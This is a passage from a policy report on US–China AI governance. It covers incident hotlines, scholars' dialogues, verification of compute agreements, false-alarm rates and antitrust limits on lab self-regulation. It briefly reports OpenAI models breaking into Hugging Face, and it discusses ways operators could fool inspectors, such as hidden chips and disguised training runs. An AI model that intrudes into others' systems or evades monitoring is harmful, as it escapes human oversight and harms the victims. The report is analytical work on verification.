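| Trigger | "Serious" incidents involving a country's own models | A definition that both sides would apply to the same event in the same way |
| Operator | Not stated | A named office in each country, staffed day and night |
| Deadline | "Prompt" warnings | A number of hours, counted from the first suspicion |
| After an alert | Not stated | Rules on follow-up questions and confidentiality |

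Choosing an operator will be difficult because authority over AI is scattered in both countries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices that help govern frontier AI, none of them clearly responsible for model evaluation. In China, authority is similarly divided among ministries, security services and the military. In both countries, the people with political authority are often not the ones who know how to test models. China's counterpart to a government AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, but the association has no obvious power to make a company hand over an incident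 report.

Earlier hotlines give reason for caution. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A telephone line existed by February 2023, but China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. Officials in a crisis may not want to speak before their leaders have settled on a position.

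Written notices could avoid part of this problem, because a duty officer can accept one without committing the government to anything, whereas a call needs a senior person to answer. The United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear risk reduction centres in 1988 to exchange routine messages, such as notices of missile launches, so the staff were used to the system before any emergency. American and Chinese officials could likewise begin with test messages and reports of minor incidents.

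Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the reporters Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two countries to accept that they share vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. He thinks agreed contacts and a classification of incidents would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, also thinks the system would be easy to set up, but doubts that the governments will use it effectively. Lim and Kok think the private sector is the missing element.

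The lack of a channel between Washington and Beijing would have mattered in July if OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face. The bank would have had to report the attack to Chinese officials within hours, but OpenAI might have taken five more days to disclose its role, as it did in the real case. Even with a perfect channel, Washington would have had no facts to pass on during those five days, and Beijing might have taken the break-in for an American state operation. A common reporting standard for labs would help the channel most by getting the facts to the American government sooner.

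The Chinese government can compel its companies to report incidents, but the Chinese side has a different gap, because many of these companies release open-weight models and may not know what other people have done with them. An attack by a modified Chinese model might reach the reporting channel only if the victim's government raised it.

### Scientists and scholars

Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together prominent scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called for an international body to help countries adopt minimum safety measures, including model registration, disclosure,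 and tripwires that would signal danger. Registration and disclosure overlap with what American labs might put in a shared standard, so Chinese scientists have already endorsed some of its possible content.

The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, published a paper on verification on 24 November 2026 by Shih and eleven colleagues from both sides, including Wang Dong of Peking University and the American scholar Jeffrey Ding. They say that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will require more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. The joint authorship doesn't show that a security ministry would let an inspector in, but it does show that well-placed scholars in China can write openly about verification with Americans, which would be surprising if Beijing regarded the subject as a trap.

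Such contacts are also easy to lose. Accusations of spying ended the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories in 1999, and AI researchers now work amid accusations of theft.

### Grievances on both sides

On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless". Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation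 as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

This dispute damages trust more than it limits what the two sides could safely share. Distilling a model requires large amounts of its output, and an incident notice or a description of test conditions contains almost none. Detailed accounts of training methods or long samples of a model's reasoning would be riskier to share, and American labs would have good grounds to keep them out of any common report.

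The Asia Society's contacts in Shanghai said that export controls and American blacklists had replaced tariffs as China's main grievance, and that removing companies from the blacklists was the goodwill gesture they most wanted. Several argued that limits on computing power make AI less safe, because labs have less left over for testing. They are partly right, because a lab short of chips will put its products first. But testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so a lab that hardly tests its models does so partly by choice.

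The American government has kept chips out of the safety talks. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were excluded from the September meeting, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen the subject. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes unusually warm relations between the two leaders alongside unresolved disputes over chips. Separating the subjects lets safety talks continue during the trade dispute, but it leaves the Americans with little to offer in return for Chinese disclosure.

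Openly released models also divide the two sides. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models and treats them as a serious and growing threat. Bessent has called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous". Yet open release makes some checks easier. American testers can download a Chinese model and examine it thoroughly without Beijing's permission, while Chinese testers have no such access to the leading American models. A standard that defined responsible labs as those that keep their weights secret would put most Chinese developers in breach from the start. A requirement to test models before release with their safeguards removed would apply to open and closed models alike.

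Chinese officials also have evidence for their suspicion that safety rules are a means of containment. Lim and Kok note that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in his September essay calling for a slowdown, also warned that the whole world would be in serious danger if China moved ahead in AI. Bessent defended the Shenzhen understanding while insisting that American labs must keep their lead. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees this "zero sum" attitude as the main problem, though he still expects cooperation on certain common interests. American officials could answer that they want a lead because they distrust China's government, and that reporting accidents serves both countries whoever is ahead. Even if both points are true, Beijing would still judge every proposed rule by its effect on the race.

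### Who would write the standard

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek applying to an American body for certified auditors, or the Chinese government allowing it. The authority's rules would also come from companies that don't offer their main models in China, and at least one of them, Anthropic, supports limits on China's chip supply.

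Chinese institutions might still copy the rules. The AI Industry Alliance produced a text much like the Seoul commitments within seven months, and far more Chinese companies signed it than had signed the original. Shanghai AI Lab built its tests on international practice. These examples suggest that Chinese bodies object less to the content of foreign standards than to foreign control over them. In Shanghai in July, Xi called for common governance rules and technical standards.

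| Forum | Beijing | Washington | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority run by US labs | Might copy the rules, unlikely to join | Might adopt the rules | No Chinese say in the text |
| International standards bodies | Already takes part | Already takes part | Slow revision |
| United Nations | Preferred main channel | Opposes global regulation | Many members, so probably shallow |
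| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its own proposal | Very unlikely to join | Chinese leadership of the body |
| US–China dialogue | Accepts it alongside the UN | Accepts it | Few details, and dependent on the two leaders |

Beijing has consistently favoured the UN. Asked in September whether dialogue with the US was a sufficient framework for governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the UN as the main channel but would keep talking to the US, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, has proposed a UN-centred system with cross-border evaluations, early warning and emergency response. These functions are close to those American labs want to standardise, but Trump's position in Shenzhen rules out the UN as the forum for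 now.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat. It could attract developing countries that want access to the technology and have had little say in American or European rules. As a basis for an agreement with the United States, it has the same defect as the Standards Authority, because one side would be joining the other's organization.

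Established standards bodies and the US-China dialogue could divide the work. The international committee on AI standards already includes both countries and could settle what changes slowly, such as the definition of an incident and the fields on a reporting form. Test methods go out of date within months, so American and Chinese specialists would do better to compare them directly in the dialogue.

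The labs could do all of this without a Chinese member. They could publish their reporting form and test conditions in full, and TC260 or CAICT could issue a Chinese version under its own name. Officials could then compare the two texts line by line and agree on which entries mean the same thing. This requires the texts to be public, and Washington has not published its framework for testing models before release.

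## Could a rival government verify compliance?

A shared company standard produces evidence for people who trust the reviewer, but rivals negotiating a treaty need evidence that would persuade a government that expects the other side to cheat. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance on this difficulty. Asked whether the United States would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

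Better company reports would not answer Vance's question. Self-reporting does not replace outside verification, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Even the deepest audits now possible cannot rule out deception by a lab, and a rival would also suspect the lab's government. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) plan for an opponent that would keep possession of the chips and spend billions of dollars on AI, and possibly billions more on fooling inspectors.

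### From a vague goal to a checkable claim

Most governments could promise "no unsafe deployment", because the phrase doesn't say what they would have to do. Shih and colleagues examine how to turn such goals into concrete claims that another country can check. For this goal, the steps might be:

1. The goal is that no developer deploys an unsafe model.
2. The rule is that no developer runs a model at large scale before it has passed agreed tests of whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction.
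3. The claim is that every model that ran on more than 1,000 chips at a named data centre in March had passed those tests beforehand.
4. The evidence is a list of the models, their test results and a record showing that nothing else ran on the chips.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests verifying a similar claim, that certain chips are running a specific model that has passed certain tests. Amodo, which builds verification tools, would apply this check to a lab's internal research too, so the lab could not avoid it by keeping a model to itself.

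A claim precise enough to check may miss the original goal, since a model can pass every agreed test and still be dangerous. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the choice of rules that really reduce danger as a separate problem, and still a hard one. They divide the checking itself into four tasks:

- confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the declared computation
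- confirm that those models, and the data and code behind them, have the required properties, such as a test result
- account for everything else that known data centres did
- make sure that nobody has hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips

Company standards mostly help establish the properties of declared models. If labs keep good records, the standards also help somewhat with the accounting, but they provide almost no information about hidden chips.

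### People, proofs and sensors

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others. Other studies describe in more detail how they would work.

Oversight relies on inspectors, whom the host allows to count chips, read records and question staff so they can judge whether its declarations are true. Governments could start soon, since they already inspect nuclear and chemical sites. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, an inspector can see whether a cluster is training a large model by reading the code running on it, without any special hardware.

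An inspector who examines a lab's code might steal it, or the host might show the inspector false code. Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower schemes, which need no new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

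Proof replaces some of that human judgement with calculation. In a scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, equipment in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each batch of data. This is a short string of characters that doesn't reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it. Combined with random checks, the process could run as follows:

1. The operator hands over the commitments as the work happens and keeps the data.
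2. Inspectors later choose some batches at random.
3. The operator loads those batches into a neutral data centre that both governments have built and secured.
4. Computers there confirm that the batches match the commitments, and repeat the work to see whether they get the same result.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Random selection keeps the cost down. If an operator has falsified 1 per cent of its batches, inspectors who check 300 will find at least one false batch with probability

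1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating randomly chosen batches of a data centre's work to check them, using devices that copy the traffic on its network. The copied records could show which chip carried out each operation of a model and when. Inspectors who checked 300 batches out of 30,000 would repeat only 1 per cent of the work. If the operator had falsified one batch in a thousand, they would find a false one just 26 per cent of the time.

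These schemes fail if the operator can tamper with the equipment that makes the commitments. Leading chips already have features that can prove which code they ran, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make other hardware pass for that chip. Repeating a computation exactly is also hard, because AI models can give slightly different results on different runs.

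Infrastructure monitoring uses chip counts, power readings and network traffic to set an upper limit on what a data centre could have done. One method divides the chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections would hinder large training runs, which usually need thousands of chips to exchange a lot of data, but would have little effect on a finished model answering text questions, which needs to exchange very little. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this is one of the most effective options for an agreement that has to start soon, but it might block permitted work with images or video, and better methods of training across slow connections could defeat it.

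Another method adds up the work that inspectors have confirmed and asks what is left:

unexplained computation = capacity − confirmed use

Even a small unverified share of a large cluster's capacity can be a lot of computation. At full speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If inspectors accounted for 95 per cent of that, the other 5 per cent would be 1.3 × 10²⁵, more than the threshold for extra duties under the EU AI Act. To enforce the 10²⁴ ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent. Real clusters never reach full speed, so much of the unverified share would be idle time, which the operator would have to prove.

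Honest records can also understate how much computation a training run used, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheat could give the same explanation to hide a secret run. Training is also fairly easy to disguise from inspectors who have only power readings, since slowing it by around 20 per cent might make it look like ordinary use of a finished model.

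### How soon could any of this work?

Scher and Thiergart's survey of 2024 estimated how long each method would need before governments could use it.

| Method | What it would show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and check their identities | Declared chips are still in place | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The groups are not jointly training a large model | Under 1 year |
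| Power and network readings, compared with approved work | Chips are still doing what inspectors approved | Under 2 years |
| Signals from chips to distant servers | Roughly where the chips are | 2–4 years |
| Repeating part of a declared training run | The declared training took place | 1–5 years |
| Secure monitoring processors attached to chips | What each chip is doing | 2–5 years |

These times assume that somebody does the work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) 2026 *Summary* of the survey still warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a state. Companies now sell more chips designed to run finished models, which would make it easier to separate running models from training them, but MIRI thinks a determined state might manage to train on these chips anyway.

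In their Oxford Martin report, Harack and colleagues rate how well states could verify whole agreements. They find that states could already verify a joint project to which they all contribute resources. States could also verify some transfers of chips or of knowledge about AI risks, if the sender accepts the danger of misuse. They cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues expect that they could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, the rating improves only from "very limited" to "limited".

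That optimism is more persuasive because the report's plans are meant to work even if developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty covers.

Harack and colleagues prefer separate monitoring devices to new features inside AI chips. Redesigning the chips could require help from Nvidia and Huawei, and replacing enough of the old ones would take years. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices can use older, simpler chips that the two sides inspect or manufacture together. They suggest that focused work could produce and install such devices in as little as several months, but leave open how difficult and expensive it would be to monitor whole networks this way.

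Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in AI chips, and two use external devices that monitor the network or measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If fully developed, each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a failure in one would not ruin the system. For now, the layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but a state could probably get around the technical ones. The plan covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

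The burdens of verification are less clear than its timelines. Besides requiring equipment, an agreement could slow permitted work, expose secrets or start late while engineers finish the monitors. In the model of a frontier AI pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), countries can sustain cooperation if the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. A state that gains little would therefore reject even fairly cheap inspections.

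Verification methods still need practical trials. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots and having hostile testers try to defeat the equipment, and suggest that companies could volunteer. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

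A trial can start before the design is complete. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system whose legal powers and precedents would let governments close the gaps quickly once they wanted to. A lab could host monitors on one cluster that runs an openly available model, and engineers could stage a violation there, as the French chemical plant did.

### When most alarms are false

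Even good monitors will sometimes accuse honest operators. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 data centres, of which ten are cheating. A monitor flags 90 per cent of the cheats but also 5 per cent of the honest centres. On average it will catch nine cheats and flag 49.5 honest centres, so the chance that an alarm is real is

9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15 per cent

More than four alarms in five would be false, even though the monitor classifies most centres correctly. Adding a second check with the same error rates would make alarms considerably more reliable if its mistakes were independent of the first check's.

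| Rule for raising an alarm | Cheats caught, of 10 | Honest centres flagged, of 990 | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check is positive | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Two checks are both positive | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Three checks are all positive | 7.3 | 0.1 | 98% |
| At least one of two checks is positive | 9.9 | 96.5 | 9% |

Accusing a state only when multiple checks agree protects honest states from false accusations but lets more cheats escape. Inspectors can reduce this problem by asking questions after one positive check and making an accusation only after the result is confirmed.

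The improvement from a second monitor depends on its errors being independent of the first's. An unusual but legal task might disturb both the power readings and the network traffic. If the second monitor wrongly flagged half of the honest centres that the first had already flagged, only 25 per cent of the centres flagged by both would be breaking the rules. Following a sensor alarm with staff interviews or a visit would probably help more than adding another sensor, because interviews and visits are prone to different errors from sensors. Human and technical checks are therefore worth combining even when one looks sufficient.

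Governments may also interpret the same alarm differently. A government that thinks 10 per cent of the other side's centres are cheating would put the chance that a single alarm is real at 67 per cent, not 15. With monthly checks, an honest centre would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the errors were independent. A state planning to cheat might also cause false alarms deliberately until inspectors stopped following them up. A treaty should therefore specify what happens after an alarm, including how soon inspectors may visit.

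Governments have accepted imperfect verification before. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz defended a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, saying that absolute verification did not exist but that the treaty's successive layers of checks were good enough. How good the checks need to be depends on how much harm a secret violation could do. Harack and colleagues note that states accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because major powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Few governments would doubt that a rival's secret superintelligence project was a serious threat.

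### Too little transparency, or too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring is the main reason rivals rarely agree to stop arms races, even though these are expensive. A state has to reveal enough about its weapons to prove that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers its own security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains how information from monitoring can reveal other military capabilities or targets.

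The argument comes down to comparing two quantities. Call the least access that would reliably expose a violation v, and the most access that a state can safely allow s. A verified agreement is possible only if

v ≤ s

Verification can become harder as the stakes rise. When a secret violation would be more dangerous, a rival government demands more access. When AI is more valuable to a country's armed forces, that country can safely reveal less. The strict agreements that would matter most may therefore be the hardest to verify, even if the monitoring equipment works.

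An inspector could confirm that a lab tested the same model it later ran by comparing the weights directly, but a single leaked copy could give away what the lab spent years developing. No American government would let Chinese inspectors carry such files out of a lab, and Beijing would be just as protective of a secret Chinese model. Cryptographic commitments solve part of the problem, because the inspector can compare two short strings computed from the weights and learn that the weights match without seeing them.

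An inspector who visits a data centre and counts its chips also learns how much AI work the country could do in a crisis. The network layout may show how engineers train their models, and the positions of the power supply and cooling equipment would help someone planning sabotage. If the building also houses military systems, the host might refuse the visit. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, which would be much cheaper to do before construction than after a treaty.

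Managed disclosure is one answer. As in chemical inspections, the host could cover whatever was irrelevant to the agreement. It could also delay access, so that inspectors examined last month's records instead of watching current work. The delay would reveal less about the host's immediate plans, but inspectors would also take longer to discover cheating.

Neutral equipment could reduce the conflict further. Lawfare describes privacy-preserving computation, in which one side runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other only the result and proof that it used the right code and data. This lowers v, because the inspector needs less access to learn the same thing. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University, calls Anthropic's cautious release of its Mythos model a claim to the moral high ground. Readers in Beijing who share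 that suspicion may accept mathematical proof more readily than an American auditor's word.

Neither side could simply trust a neutral data centre, however. The host would worry that it might leak model weights, and the inspecting state would worry that it might give false results. The inspecting state might also want to keep its tests secret so that the host could not train a model to pass them, but the host would then have to let secret code run on its most valuable files. Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve.

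Events, as well as technology, can change how much inspection a state will accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections partly because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war. A serious AI accident could similarly make leaders accept more exposure. Vaynman finds that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can also create an opening. Rivals that previously relied on informal understandings may then choose a lightly monitored agreement, while those that expected deception may risk intensive inspections. Testing verification methods beforehand would not create such an opening, but the methods would be ready if one came.

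### Projects that nobody declares

A state could comply at every declared data centre and still train a forbidden model elsewhere. Company standards would not expose this secret project, because the lab's public reports could all be true. The project might not involve a known lab, or it might start from stolen weights and need much less computing power than training from scratch.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten ways of detecting forbidden AI training and data centres by what they require. A government can use satellites and other national intelligence methods with little or no permission from the suspected state. Inspections require access, and some technical checks require rules about advanced hardware. A state might be able to evade each of these methods.

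Satellites can show a large building with unusual power and cooling, but not reliably what the computers inside are doing. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for secret data centres could work if a violation required more than 50,000 chips, but that smaller sites would be too easy to hide. They suggest tracking the chips from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced chips when they wrote, and the machines that equip those factories come from a very narrow supply chain.

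Existing chips are the weak point in verification because millions are already in use and nobody has tracked them in a central register. If a country had five million and inspectors accounted for 99.9 per cent, 5,000 could still be missing. At full speed, 5,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days, or roughly two months at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed. Spreading them across several buildings would make them harder to find and would probably slow the work only somewhat.

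People are harder to hide in some ways. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI or to designing and making advanced chips, so intelligence agencies could notice if many of them disappeared from public work. Confidential reporting channels at labs might help if staff learned of a government project. These channels would protect an American engineer far better than a Chinese one, and might not protect either if the work was classified.

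Some dangerous work needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could check limits on research itself, such as work on making AI more capable. It deliberately leaves open which research should be forbidden, and negotiators would have to decide that before anyone could verify compliance. A researcher with a good idea may also leave much less physical evidence than a data centre does.

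Cheating also gets easier the longer a pause lasts. Gan points out that computing power could keep growing while the pause holds leading models at a fixed level, so a secret project would catch up faster and other countries would have less time to respond after detecting it. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation remains sustainable only through month 18.9. That figure depends on the model's assumptions and isn't a forecast. But several hardware methods in Scher and Thiergart's survey would take longer than that to develop, so a pause that began with human inspectors might end before better monitors were ready.

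### Which agreements the labs could help to verify

Labs could make their ordinary records more useful to future inspectors with little extra work. Each day, a lab could give a neutral body a cryptographic commitment to its computing and incident logs, a short code computed from the logs that reveals none of their contents. Inspectors who gained access to the logs two years later could use these codes to check that nobody had rewritten them, including the record of what the lab knew about an incident and when. They would still need other evidence that the logs were true and complete when the lab wrote them.

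| Possible agreement | What labs' standards could contribute | What a rival would still need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of incidents | Common definitions, preserved logs and dated reports | Incidents that a government orders a lab to hide |
| Common test methods | Complete records of test conditions | Whether the lab tested the model it actually uses |
| Mutual recognition of audits | Trained auditors and comparable findings | Whether a state helped the lab to deceive them |
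| Testing before large-scale use | Test results and records of internal models | Whether other models ran on the same chips |
| Training limits at declared data centres | Computing totals and logs in a common form | Whether the logs cover every chip |
| No AI cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals | Some records of misuse | Who ordered an attack, and with which model |
| Limits on AI-enabled weapons | Almost nothing | Software inside weapons that armies keep secret |
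| Limits on AI research | Reports from staff | Work that uses few chips or happens outside labs |
| No secret state projects | Almost nothing beyond reports from staff | Missing chips, hidden sites and stolen weights |

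## What could hold labs and governments to the standards?

Detecting violations deters them only if consequences follow. A company that breaks a shared standard can face fines, lawsuits or lost contracts, because a government has power over it. No authority has that power over a state that breaks an international agreement, so other states have to penalize it themselves. The labs' own arrangements do little to hold either companies or states to the standards, since the Accord sets no penalties and the planned Standards Authority's powers are undecided.

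### A standard without penalties

American chemical manufacturers have tried self-regulation without penalties. Their main trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much. Firms graded their own progress every year, and the association never expelled one for falling short.

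King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical firms. They used the federal register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which between 130 and 160 were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

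Responsible Care members polluted more than similar firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The chemical industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. The evidence that members did worse is not conclusive. It weakened when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, though that test had little data to draw on because few firms joined or left. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care didn't make its members improve faster.

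King and Lenox suggest that a common label can hide careless firms by making them look like careful ones. They could expose the problem only because federal law made every large plant report its emissions in the same form, whether or not it had joined the program. The Accord carries the same risk, and nobody could run an equivalent study of AI labs today.

The chemical industry later added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. American nuclear plants faced such a threat alongside peer review, since a federal regulator could close a plant.

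### Where FINRA gets its power

The labs have modelled their Standards Authority on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers. FINRA gets its power from Congress. FINRA (2017) told a House committee that Congress extended self-regulation in 1938 to brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges, because direct supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have needed a much larger agency and more public money. The law requires brokers to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA*.

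| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Voluntary |
| Effect of expulsion | A firm can lose its right to deal with the public | A lab could go on selling its models |
| Supervisor | SEC | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and career bans | Undecided |

FINRA is a self-regulator that oversees more than 3,300 firms, according to *SEC's Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The SEC in turn checks FINRA, and the GAO found that it began 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in three years.

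Those powers have made FINRA unpopular. *Lawmakers Question Finra's Authority as Investor Group Warns of Arbitration Changes* (Rozen, 2026) describes a hearing in March at which members of both parties asked whether FINRA should exist. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, blames FINRA's rules for much of the decline in the number of small brokers. A body run by three of the largest AI labs would face the same complaint and have less legal authority to answer it.

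### What competitors may agree on

The labs could try to set penalties by contract, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification.

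*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this distinction to several ways of pausing AI development. The table adds some milder agreements.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Labs use a common reporting form or test method | Low, if it doesn't shut out rivals |
| Labs exchange facts about incidents | Fairly low, if they leave out prices and launch plans |
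| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Substantial, though easier to defend than a direct pact |
| Labs agree with one another to pause | High, because courts may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| Labs agree not to deal with a company that breaks the standard | High, because courts usually condemn boycotts |

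The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defectors, also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, despite the association's argument that price competition would endanger the public. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body for AI engineers, comparable to a medical association, might be treated more leniently if it barred members from building unsafe systems. The paper presents this only as a plausible argument for a rule-of-reason hearing, which the engineers might still lose.

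If the Standards Authority withdrew a small developer's certificate and the large labs that also rent out computing power then agreed to stop serving that developer, it could sue the labs for conspiring against a competitor. The developer would have a weaker case if the authority only published an accurate finding and each customer decided independently how to respond. Publishing findings is therefore the safest penalty for a private body to impose, provided outsiders can see the evidence.

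Labs have reason to be cautious about agreements with each other, because a defendant that loses an antitrust suit pays three times the damage. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' own public statements. The plaintiffs don't object to labs asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Competitors may generally lobby together for a rule they could not lawfully impose themselves, but informal approval from officials is not enough to protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly propped up prices, although they said federal officials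 had known and approved.

### Protection for safety work

Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law prevents labs from working together on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, they can ask the Justice Department for a letter saying whether it would challenge a plan. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that such letters often take months. It also quotes the Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, as saying that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. In late 2024, federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have been consulting on new ones.

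New guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would therefore create two exemptions. One would let companies share information and assistance on listed dangers, including AI-assisted weapons and loss of control. The other would let them jointly delay or limit a model's development or release if they first notified the Justice Department. In court, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The government could still stop a joint delay that was likely to make the dangers worse.

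The bill would help labs exchange incident reports, but it would do less for enforcement. The exemption for sharing information expressly excludes boycotts, and neither exemption clearly covers fining a member for a false report. Notices of joint delays would stay secret, so a foreign government couldn't use them to confirm that American labs had slowed down.

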